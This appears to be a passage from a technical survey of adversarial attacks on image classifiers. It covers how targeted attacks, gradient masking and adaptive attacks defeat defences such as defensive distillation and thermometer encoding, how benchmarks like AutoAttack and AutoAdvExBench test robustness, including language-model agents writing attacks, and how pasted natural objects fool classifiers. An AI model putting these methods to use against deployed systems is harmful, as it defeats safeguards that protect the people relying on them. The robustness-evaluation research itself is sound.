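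An attack also needs to change the image more if it must make the model confident in the target label. *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* (Labib, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) introduces a version of DeepFool with a chosen label and a minimum confidence. Ordinary DeepFool turned a picture of a goose into an "albatross" at 49% confidence, with a change of 0.23% of the largest possible $\ell_2$ distance. The new version turned it into a "mongoose" at 95% confidence, with a change of 1.57%. Both the choice of label and the higher confidence could have contributed to the increase. In a separate ImageNet test that kept the attack targeted and varied only the confidence, the average change rose from 1.44% with no minimum to 2.03% with a minimum of 90%. That is an increase of about 40%, so most of the sevenfold difference for the goose probably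 came from the choice of label.

A badly chosen target makes an adversarial example harder to find and puts it further from the original input. When Tariolle and Yger aimed at a random wrong label instead of the leading one, SimBA's success rate on ResNet50 fell to 14%, compared with 43% with no target. Square Attack's success rate fell from 81% to 53%. Fixing a target helped only when the model already gave that label a relatively high score.

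Restrictions on $S$ have the same effect. When Carlini and Wagner could fit the perturbation to one picture, they reached a random target on Inception-v3 with a largest change that averaged 0.006. Akhtar and colleagues allowed nearly ten times as much for a pattern that had to work across a whole class, and it still failed on 29% of the pictures. Requiring a chosen label and restricting $S$ also compound each other's difficulty. The black-box search in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* did well in easier settings but couldn't compete with other algorithms when it had to reach a chosen label using low-resolution changes.

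This makes failed attacks hard to interpret. On Inception-v3, the one-step attack reached a random target label only 2% of the time, while an iterative version of the same method, similar to PGD, reached it 99% of the time. A researcher whose attack misses a suspected fault needs to try a stronger search before concluding that the fault isn't there.

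## How is the weak point of a particular defence found and attacked?

An attack can also fail because the defence has corrupted the gradient that guides it, which researchers call gradient masking. If the gradient is zero, random or pointing the wrong way, the search doesn't find an adversarial example and the model keeps its accuracy, even though images it would misclassify may lie as close to the original as before. Attackers can get past this defence once they work out why the search is failing.

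*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives a deliberately trivial example in which an undefended network's logits are rounded to very fine steps. The rounded logits are piecewise constant, so their gradient is zero or undefined everywhere. Rounding hardly changes the model's labels or its adversarial examples, and an attacker can find those examples as easily as before by estimating the gradient from the logits at two slightly separated points.

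Designers of defences usually report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still labels correctly under attack. The common test on CIFAR-10 allows an $\ell_\infty$ budget of about 0.031, or 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The CIFAR-10 accuracies below use that budget unless stated otherwise.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training two networks of the same size. The first learns from ordinary labels, then gives each training picture a set of probabilities, such as 80% "seven" and 20% "one". The second learns from those probabilities. The researchers expected this to smooth the second network's responses, so that a small change to a picture would have less effect.

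Both rounds of training divide the logits by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. After training, the network runs at $T=1$. Papernot and colleagues tested it with an attack that changes a few pixels to reach a chosen label. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They also found that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of $10^{30}$, which they thought explained the protection. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) later reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

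The tiny gradients were a side effect of large logits. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times as large, and the division is removed after training. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, added up the absolute values of the logits for each picture and found an average total of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at $T=100$.

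Consider again the photograph of a dog with logits 5.0 for "dog", 4.2 for "wolf" and 1.0 for "ostrich". Multiplying them by 100 cuts the probability of "wolf" from 31% to about $2\times10^{-35}$ and that of "ostrich" to about $10^{-174}$. In the 32-bit arithmetic that such networks use, "ostrich" becomes exactly 0 and "dog" exactly 1. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of the usual loss, which shows what happens next:

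$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

With $p_y=1$ and every other probability at or near zero, each term vanishes. But multiplying all the logits by the same number doesn't change their order, so every picture that fooled the network before still fools it.

The few-pixel attack could also use the logits directly, but that version failed for a different reason. It gave changes in all logits equal weight, so it might skip a pixel that helped the target label because changing that pixel also raised the logit of a label with no chance of being chosen. This problem was worse when the logits were larger.

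Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by again dividing the logits by $T$ before computing the probabilities, but only in the attacker's copy of the network. With this and two smaller changes, the attack produced the chosen wrong digit 96.4% of the time and altered 4.7% of the pixels. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, although they had tuned it for distilled ones.

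A month later, Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks with their logit-gap objective, which does not use the probabilities. The attack reached every target on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, though distillation forced somewhat larger changes. For a random target, the average $\ell_2$ change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

They also tested their diagnosis by varying the temperature. The old attack's success rate had fallen from 91% at $T=1$ to 24% at $T=5$ and 0.5% at $T=100$, so a higher temperature seemed to give more protection. Under the new attack, temperature barely correlated with how much a picture had to change (−0.05). This is good evidence that the temperature had been disabling attacks rather than moving the wrong answers further away. The fast gradient sign method still failed after they divided the logits by $T$, and this remained unexplained.

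### Repairing a broken gradient

Distillation was one case of a common problem. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' developers argued that they would resist attackers with white-box access, but gave no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defence itself masks the gradients. Athalye and colleagues identified three causes of this masking and developed a way to overcome each.

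**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence contains sudden steps or unstable arithmetic. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

To get a usable gradient through thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding in the forward pass, which computes the network's answer from its input. They replaced each sudden step in the encoding with a differentiable ramp only in the backward pass, which computes the gradient from output to input. The answers therefore come from the defended model, and the gradient is slightly wrong but still useful over many small changes to the input. Using a differentiable approximation in both passes worked far less well against thermometer encoding,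 and it didn't work at all against one other defence.

Many defences begin with a function $g$ that cleans up the picture before a classifier $f$ labels it. Since $g(x)$ should look much like $x$, the attacker can pretend in the backward pass that $g$ does nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

Thermometer encoding alone kept 50% accuracy under its designers' attack, but accuracy fell to 0% under a stronger one. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. The designers had trained the network against their own weak attack, so it had not learned to resist the stronger one.

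**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices each time they run. One ImageNet defence resized every photograph at random and then padded it at random to a fixed size. A gradient computed for one size and position may be no help with the next. The remedy, called expectation over transformation, is to average the gradient over several random transformations $t$ at every step:

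$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

The designers had tested an attack on a small, fixed set of transformations, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed attacking a larger set as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled new transformations at every step of their attack and reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted the attack as successful only if the model misclassified the picture all ten times. Against another defence, which switched off neurons at random, averaging ten gradients per step was enough for the attack to succeed.

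**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a long chain of computations before classifying. The gradient through the chain is a product of one factor per step. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about $10^{-30}$, and a hundred factors of 1.5 to about $4\times10^{17}$. In Defense-GAN, the chain is a search that replaces each picture with a similar one that an image generator can produce, in the hope that the generator cannot produce adversarial examples.

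Reparameterisation lets the attacker avoid passing the gradient through the long chain of computation in the clean-up step $g$. The attacker writes the image as $x=h(z)$, choosing $h$ so that $g$ leaves its outputs unchanged, $g(h(z))=h(z)$, and then searches over $z$. For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the image generator.

Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures of handwritten digits. A perfect clean-up step would have left them unchanged, and accuracy would have been 0%. But Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and changed the pictures enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using a stand-in gradient, succeeded 45% of the time. A stand-in gradient also reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, a similar defence for CIFAR-10, from 46% to 9%. Reparameterisation therefore has less experimental support in this study than the other two remedies.

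Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven defences as completely circumvented and Defense-GAN as partly circumvented. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and they could not reduce the accuracy of either below the claimed level.

### Signs of a masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack beats a many-step one.
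- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients find none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

When an attacker with more information or more freedom does no better than one with less, this suggests that the search for adversarial examples is failing. This happened with the adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding. Its designers' white-box attack reduced its accuracy only to 80%, but examples transferred from another network reduced it to 67%.

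Error-correcting codes, a defence that combines many networks, reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture into the same uniform grey. This was another sign of a flawed evaluation. Its designers had argued that their accuracy curve ruled out gradient masking.

Some designers then treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network and argued that the five signs miss some cases of masking. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

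### Finding the part that matters

By 2020 nearly all designers of defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech, and circumvented all of them without needing new techniques. They attribute the failure of the earlier evaluations to poor method, such as reusing an adaptive attack built for a different defence.

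In one method, the attacker first reads the defence's paper and code and writes down guesses about why the defence might fail. The attacker then looks for the component the defence depends on and chooses the simplest loss that tests it. The attacker adds complications only when the simple attack fails, because a simple attack is easier to debug.

One defence, a generative classifier, looked especially hard to attack. It used three networks and random sampling, scored each label by adding up four terms, and had a separate detector that rejected suspicious inputs. Researchers compared the four terms across labels and found that only one varied much, so that term almost entirely determined which label the classifier chose. Running PGD on that term alone brought accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

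The detector still caught some of these pictures. On CIFAR-10, however, the whole defence took the features of a standard pretrained network as its input. The researchers changed each picture until its features matched those of a normal picture from another class, as Sabour and colleagues had done. Every later component, including the detector, then received almost the same data as for a normal picture, and the attack always succeeded.

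Choosing the loss is difficult. Tramèr and colleagues require it to be consistent, so that a higher loss always brings the attack closer to success. Their clearest example is asymmetrical adversarial training, a defence that had passed such careful tests that they first expected it to withstand their attacks. It combines a normal classifier with one detector for each label. If the classifier labels a picture "wolf", the system rejects the picture unless the "wolf" detector also gives it a high score.

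The designers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong labels. That detector might be the one for "ostrich" while the classifier's answer was "wolf", and raising its score would achieve nothing. Tramèr and colleagues instead fixed one wrong label $t$ and maximised

$$L(x',t)=\begin{cases}m_t(x') & \text{if } m_t(x')<\kappa,\\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

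where $m_t$ is the margin by which $t$ leads the other labels in the classifier, $h_t$ is the score from the detector for $t$, and $\kappa$ is a small safety margin. The search makes the classifier answer $t$ and then works only on the detector for $t$. They repeated this for every wrong label and kept the best result. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

The table gives more of their results on CIFAR-10.

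| Defence | What the earlier test got wrong | Reported accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Error-correcting codes | Unstable arithmetic spoiled the gradient | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (budget 0.01) | The search stopped too early | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | It averaged finished perturbations instead of gradients | 57% | 44% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | The loss rewarded irrelevant detectors | 30% | 11% |

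These successful attacks differ in how much they reveal about the defences. For error-correcting codes, the researchers found the fault in the implementation, where the designers had added an unnecessary series of exponentials and logarithms, and removed it before attacking. They didn't need to identify a fault to break ensemble diversity. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps instead of 10 lowered it to 10%. Repeating the search and adding a different kind of attack lowered it further. These results show that the defence didn't work, but they don't explain why anyone should have expected it to fail.

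Mixup inference blends each input with other pictures. The attack on it left accuracy at 44% because the underlying network was adversarially trained and already had 42.5% accuracy without the defence, so mixup inference had added only 1.5 percentage points.

### When is a fixed suite of attacks enough?

Designing a separate attack for every defence takes expertise, and the results depend on who designs it. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that anyone can run without adjusting settings. It consists of four attacks, and the model counts as fooled on a picture if any of them succeeds.

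Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with large steps and check their progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, they halve the step size and resume from the best picture so far. One version uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a ratio of logit differences, which doesn't change when the logits are rescaled, and targets the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

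Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack suite on 49 models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, where the two figures were within 0.03 percentage points of each other. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. AutoAttack would therefore have exposed many exaggerated claims without anyone studying the individual defences.

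AutoAttack works well when one of its four attacks happens to avoid the defence's fault. Tramèr and colleagues also studied a defence that replaces the usual training loss with distances to fixed points, which produced a top logit near 0 and others near −200, much as distillation had done. AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD left accuracy at 89.5%, compared with 93.5% under no attack, while the version using a ratio of logit differences reduced it to 0%. The tailored attack, which directly minimised the distance to a wrong label's point, did no better, leaving accuracy under 0.5%.

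The suite also did well against ME-Net, which discards random pixels and reconstructs the picture, but only after Croce and Hein changed the PGD attacks to average 20 gradients per step, the known way to attack defences that use randomness. This lowered the accuracy under attack of a version without adversarial training from a reported 40.8% to 18.2%. Tramèr and colleagues lowered that of similar versions to between 13% and 15%.

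The gap between AutoAttack and a tailored attack is clearest on a defence called k-winners-take-all. In each layer, the defence keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which activations are kept, which makes the output jump. Between jumps, the gradient is correct within a tiny region but gives no information about the output past the next jump. The designers built the defence this way to make gradients useless.

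AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version of this defence to 18.5%. Its strongest component was Square Attack, which reduced accuracy to 20.4%, while the two versions of PGD left it at 40.0% and 32.3%, and FAB fooled the model on no further pictures. A black-box attack had beaten every white-box one, which is a warning sign of masking. Tramèr and colleagues looked at how the loss changed near a normal picture and saw that it jumped. To smooth out the jumps, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current picture at each of the attack's 100 steps. This attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

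The defence had destroyed nearly all the protection that adversarial training provides, since Mądry and colleagues' network kept 44% accuracy under AutoAttack. Someone relying on AutoAttack alone would have concluded that the defence was weak but gave some protection.

AutoAttack cannot be applied directly to many defences that reject suspicious inputs. One such defence is a detector that adds random noise to each picture and checks how far the logits shift. PGD produces examples with abnormally high confidence, and attacks that seek the smallest change produce examples that are abnormally sensitive to noise. The detector can recognise both kinds, and its designers reported that it caught 71% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues made the logits of each altered picture match those of a normal picture from another class, and the detection rate fell to between 10% and 17%. When they also averaged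 over the noise, the rate fell to zero.

According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, covers more than 120 models. It lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks, alongside the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. The second figure matters because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, anyone can build a defence that stops a given attack without being robust. A good score on a fixed suite becomes weaker evidence of robustness as more designers use that suite to develop their defences.

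### Can language models do the tailoring?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people must design adaptive attacks by hand. Five years later, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could design them, using a benchmark called *AutoAdvExBench*. An AI agent receives the code of a defence and 1,000 pictures, and must alter the pictures so that they fool the defence. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half the normal level, which is a much easier standard than reducing it to zero.

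The researchers narrowed 612,495 papers down to 46 whose code they could run, which gave them 51 real implementations of defences. They added 24 from a Google self-study course, which had rewritten published defences to make them easy to analyse.

In the March 2025 version, an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but 13% of the real defences (the paper gives the count as six of 51 in one place and nine in another). With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent broke 21% of the real defences but only 54% of the exercises. Success on tidy teaching examples was therefore a poor guide to success on real research code.

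The agent had to work in four stages, which shows where it got stuck. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, computed a gradient for 22, and succeeded with a one-step attack on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library.

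But the agent also struggled with the research itself. In one case it wrote a replacement for a missing gradient that just returned the sum of the pixel values, which gives an attack no useful direction. When a gradient existed but didn't lead towards a wrong answer, the agent never found the right fix.

Results improved within months. In the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published in July, Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and an ensemble of agents broke 87% and 37%. These figures describe models from the first half of 2025, so they do not show what current models can do, but they weaken the claim that only people can tailor an attack. AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defence, while an agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it, as Tramèr and colleagues had recommended researchers do.

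## How are a classifier's learned associations turned into misleading images?

Training rewards any pattern that predicts the labels, so a classifier can have faults even when its code has no mistakes. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, define a shortcut as an unintended decision rule that fails to generalise. In one of their examples, many of the ImageNet training photographs labelled "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, with the name of a carton factory or its contact person. None of the carton photographs in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, has one. ResNet50 labelled 76% of all validation photographs correctly but only 48% of the cartons.

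Li and colleagues then put a transparent watermark on every validation photograph. ResNet50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Across all 1,000 classes, the average probability it gave to "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, and its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Some of that fall may have occurred simply because the watermark hides part of the picture. The watermark had this effect even when its text differed from the text of watermarks in the training set, whereas attacks on models that read pasted words depend on what the text says.

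Someone who knows of a shortcut can use it to build an adversarial example by hand. In a copy/paste attack, the attacker inserts one natural image into another so that the classifier gives the wrong label. The inserted object must not belong to the target class, because if it did, the model's answer would be partly right. For example, if the target is "great white shark", a baseball pasted beside a grey whale meets this condition, but a pasted shark would not.

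### Finding the object inside the network

The researchers behind *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* got the idea for the baseball by comparing two labels. They needed to know which internal activations favoured one label over the other. For an activation vector $h$ and a label $c$ with logit $Z_c$, they estimated the contribution as

$$h\cdot\nabla_h Z_c,$$

which multiplies each neuron's activation by the rate at which the logit rises with it. Subtracting one label's estimate from the other's shows which label the activation favours.

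One of the activations that favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel" corresponded to something round, shiny and metallic, and it supported "steam locomotive" more strongly than any other label. The network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. The researchers call such detectors "multi-use" features, and they think the baseball attack worked for the same reason. For the noodle attack, they suspect instead that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans.

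Pasting in a larger baseball changed the network's label from "great white shark" to "baseball". To measure reliability, the researchers tested ten patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the class under attack. The patches produced the target label in about two in five photographs, or one in two when the researchers chose the best size and corner for each photograph. They also compared each patch with a square of random noise, to check that the patch didn't work just by covering the original object. They acknowledge that patches optimised pixel by pixel work far more reliably, that many comparisons between labels yield no usable object, and that they tested only one network.

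Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, looked for objects by describing individual neurons in words. They studied a ResNet18 that labels scenes, such as "corridor" or "swimming hole", and used photographs with 1,105 concepts marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they found the 0.5% of image positions where it was most active and searched for the concept that best matched them. They scored each match by dividing the area shared by the concept and the active positions by the area covered by either.

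A single concept often described a neuron poorly, so the researchers combined up to ten with AND, OR and NOT. One neuron that seemed to detect bullrings turned out to detect sports fields in general, except football fields. The longer descriptions raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099, which still leaves much of the neurons' behaviour unexplained. The researchers also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

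The final layer's weights show how strongly each neuron supports each scene label. One neuron that supported "swimming hole" responded to water that was not blue. When Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture blue, the network's prediction changed to "grotto", as did those of several other networks trained on the same photographs. Another neuron supported "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room", but only in the network they had examined. Mu and Andreas conclude that the first error probably comes from a bias in the shared training data and the second from a peculiarity of one model.

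They also applied the method to a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One neuron responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and supported the answer "contradiction". The model correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" follows from a sentence about three women preparing a meal. When the researchers changed it to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model answered "contradiction", although the new sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. This edit changes the right answer, so it is an adversarial example only in a loose sense.

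In this language model, the better a simple description fit a neuron, the less accurate the model tended to be on inputs that activated that neuron (a correlation of −0.60). In the scene classifier, the correlation was positive (0.31). The models probably differ because a list of objects can be good evidence for a scene, but a short rule about single words can't determine whether one sentence follows from another.

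### Letting an image generator suggest the object

In both of these methods, researchers study what the network associates with a label in general. But an object may mislead the network only when combined with what is already in the picture. Casper and colleagues therefore optimised a patch on photographs of the class they wanted to attack, and used the result as a clue to what object to paste.

Their method relies on BigGAN, a network that generates pictures. Its latents are the internal activations that it turns into an image. The researchers searched for a change $\delta$ to the latents that minimised

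$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{targ}}\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $A$ generates a patch from the altered latents, applies a random transformation $t$ such as blurring or rotation, and inserts the patch into photograph $x$ at a random location $l$ to produce the attacked picture. $C$ is the classifier under attack, and $L$ is its loss for the target label. The term $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalises fine-grained patterns. The averaging favours a feature that works across the whole class.

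A person then looks through several such patches for a motif that resembles a real object, finds photographs of that object, and pastes them in. Real photographs are needed because a generated patch may fool the network through a hidden pattern unrelated to the visible motif. The researchers chose the traffic light in the bee experiment this way. With Indian elephants as the source and "African elephant" as the target, the patches suggested adding something blue.

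The researchers compared this with a method that generates pictures to maximise a single label's score, without using the source photographs. The pictures for "fly" contained little resembling a traffic light, and those for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". So these associations seem to depend on the rest of the picture, and a search based only on the target label can miss them.

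The evidence for the pasted objects is limited. For most attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural patches on 50 photographs, then showed the six photographs in which confidence in the target rose most. The traffic light attack therefore shows that the failure can happen, but not how often.

They tested the generated patches more thoroughly. In one experiment, they made 100 patches using extra loss terms that favored patches resembling realistic objects outside the target class. They printed the ten best and photographed each beside nine everyday objects, including a banana and a toaster. The network's average confidence in the target label was 31%, more than half the average for the same patches digitally. The standard deviation was 32 percentage points, so some prints worked well and others hardly at all.

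Adversarial training helped against these attacks. The researchers trained the network to distinguish between the classes in five similar pairs, such as frying pans and woks, using both normal and attacked pictures. Its accuracy rose by an average of 60 percentage points for patches, and by 42 points across all the attack types they tried. They trained only on pairs of classes and against attacks they already knew how to make, so this doesn't show that a full classifier would resist new attacks.

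### Searching for the object automatically

A person can study only a few pairs of classes this way. Casper and colleagues automated the search with SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), which finds natural images that affect the network in the same way as generated patches.

For each pair of source and target classes, SNAFUE generates 30 patches and keeps the ten that fool the network best. It runs them through the network, a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, and records their activations in the layer just before the logits. It does the same for roughly a quarter of a million natural images, which it needs to do only once. It then selects the 300 natural images whose activations are closest in direction to those of any generated patch, leaving out any image for which the network already ranks the target label among its top ten, since that image may show the target.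 Finally, it pastes each of the 300 at random places in 50 photographs of the source class and keeps the ten that most raise the network's confidence in the target.

The researchers define the success rate as the share of patched photographs that get the target label, minus the share that get it without a patch. They first tested SNAFUE on all nine successful copy/paste attacks they knew of against ImageNet classifiers. For each one, it found natural patches that worked, and in most cases these had features similar to the ones people had found.

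They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes, pairing each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five labels that the network most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 patches this produced, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%. The best patch for each pair reached that level in 963 of the 5,000 pairs (about 19%). For all but one of the pairs, at least one patch fooled the network on at least one photograph.

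In a control experiment, the researchers cut patches from the centre of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same way. Of these patches, 10.4% had a success rate of at least 50%, so SNAFUE's patches were about two thirds as likely to reach that level. The control also shows how much the choice of classes and patches matters, since pasting in pictures of the target had almost no effect in the earlier baseline test, which used random target classes and no screening.

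Cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles. The researchers attribute these two errors to biases in the training data. Other errors seem to come from the network's internal representation. For example, black and white birds led to the label "killer whale", and parallel lines led to "spatula".

The method worked much worse on unrelated classes. The researchers attacked ten types of clothing with ten traffic-related targets, partly because pedestrians wear clothes and a car's vision system must not mistake them for something else. Only one of the 1,000 natural patches reached a 50% success rate, although the generated patches usually did. Still, for 87 of the 100 pairs, at least one natural patch worked on at least one photograph. Either SNAFUE failed to find the right objects, or few natural objects can make a network confuse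 such different things.

After the automatic search, a person still has to work out what the selected images have in common. Sometimes the images share no obvious feature, or share several, and sometimes they resemble the target class too closely. When the source was "hippopotamus" and the target was "Indian elephant", SNAFUE selected pictures of African elephants. The researchers also used a captioning model and ChatGPT to summarise each set of patches, which worked for cats and children but failed for the parallel lines.

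### From CLIP's neurons to misleading pictures

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) worked out from CLIP's neurons which objects should mislead the model, then used an image generator to make pictures of those objects. They did this instead of searching for images that fool the model.

CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into an embedding in the same space. It chooses the label whose embedding points in the direction closest to the picture's. The version studied here, ViT-B-32, encodes images with a 12-layer transformer. The encoder divides the picture into squares and keeps a vector for each square, plus one extra vector that becomes the embedding of the whole picture. Each layer adds something to these vectors.

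#### Measuring a neuron's effect

A neuron's direct contribution to the final embedding is almost the same for every picture, so it reveals little. Ablation also has a problem, because when researchers switch off one neuron, other parts of the network may compensate. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measured what they call the second-order effect, the part of a neuron's output that reaches the embedding through attention heads in later layers. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$ and picture $I$ it is

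$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_h\sum_i\big(p_i(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\big)\big(P\,W^{l',h}\,w_n\big).$$

The first bracket, which depends on the picture, multiplies the neuron's activation $p_i$ at square $i$ by $a_i^{l',h}$, the weight that attention head $h$ in layer $l'$ gives to that square. The second bracket is the same for every picture. It multiplies the vector $w_n$ that the neuron writes by the head's matrix $W^{l',h}$, then by the matrix $P$, which converts the result to the space that pictures and phrases share. The sum covers every later head and every square.

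To check that neurons' second-order effects mattered, the researchers replaced the effect of every neuron in layer 9 with its average. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6%. Ordinary ablation, which replaces the neurons' activations with their averages, lowered it only to 52.3%. The smaller drop fits the idea that other parts of the model compensate. The researchers also found that each neuron has a sizeable second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images.

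#### Turning the effect into words

The effect of a given neuron points in roughly the same direction whenever it is large. The researchers took the pictures with the largest effects and calculated their first principal component, the single direction along which they vary most. Calling that direction $r_n$, they approximated the effect as

$$\phi_n^l(I)\approx x_n(I)\,r_n+b_n,$$

where $x_n(I)$ is a number that depends on the picture and $b_n$ is the neuron's average effect. When they substituted this approximation for the real effects in a layer, CLIP's accuracy hardly changed.

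Because $r_n$ lies in the space that pictures and phrases share, it can be written as a mixture of word embeddings:

$$r_n\approx\sum_j\gamma_{j,n}\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j).$$

$M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$ is the embedding of word $t_j$ and $\gamma_{j,n}$ is its weight. The candidates were the 30,000 most common English words, and the algorithm gave nearly all of them a weight of zero. With 128 words per neuron, the mixtures matched the real directions closely enough to keep nearly all of the original accuracy. One neuron's top words included "yacht" and "cabriolet", and it most affected pictures of boats and cars. A neuron like this could lead the model to treat a boat as evidence for a car.

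#### Scoring words for a pair of classes

To find words that might make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, the researchers started with the direction from one label to the other,

$$v=M_{\text{text}}(\text{deer})-M_{\text{text}}(\text{dog}).$$

They selected the 100 neurons from layers 8 to 10 with the largest $|\langle v,r_n\rangle|$, which measures how strongly a neuron pushes the embedding towards either label. Each word's score was then

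$$w_j=\sum_n\gamma_{j,n}\,\langle v,r_n\rangle.$$

Suppose one neuron has $\langle v,r_n\rangle=0.2$ and gives the word "snow" a weight of 0.5, while another has $\langle v,r_n\rangle=-0.1$ and gives "snow" a weight of −0.4. The score for "snow" is $0.2\times0.5+(-0.1)\times(-0.4)=0.14$. A word with a high score plays a large part in neurons that matter for this choice and should favour "deer".

The researchers gave the 25 highest-scoring words to Llama 3, a language model, and instructed it to write 50 short image descriptions that included "dog" and as many of these words as possible but nothing related to deer. They removed descriptions that didn't follow the instructions, chose ten of the rest at random, and had an image generator draw ten pictures of each. They checked the pictures by hand and discarded any that showed a deer or didn't show a dog. They then had CLIP label the remaining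 pictures as "dog" or "deer".

The table compares the method with three baselines by the number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP, averaged over three runs. The first baseline chose 100 neurons at random. The second used the method's procedure but calculated the directions from the indirect effects that ordinary ablation measures. The third ignored the neurons and used the words whose embeddings were most similar to $v$.

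| True class → wrong class | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
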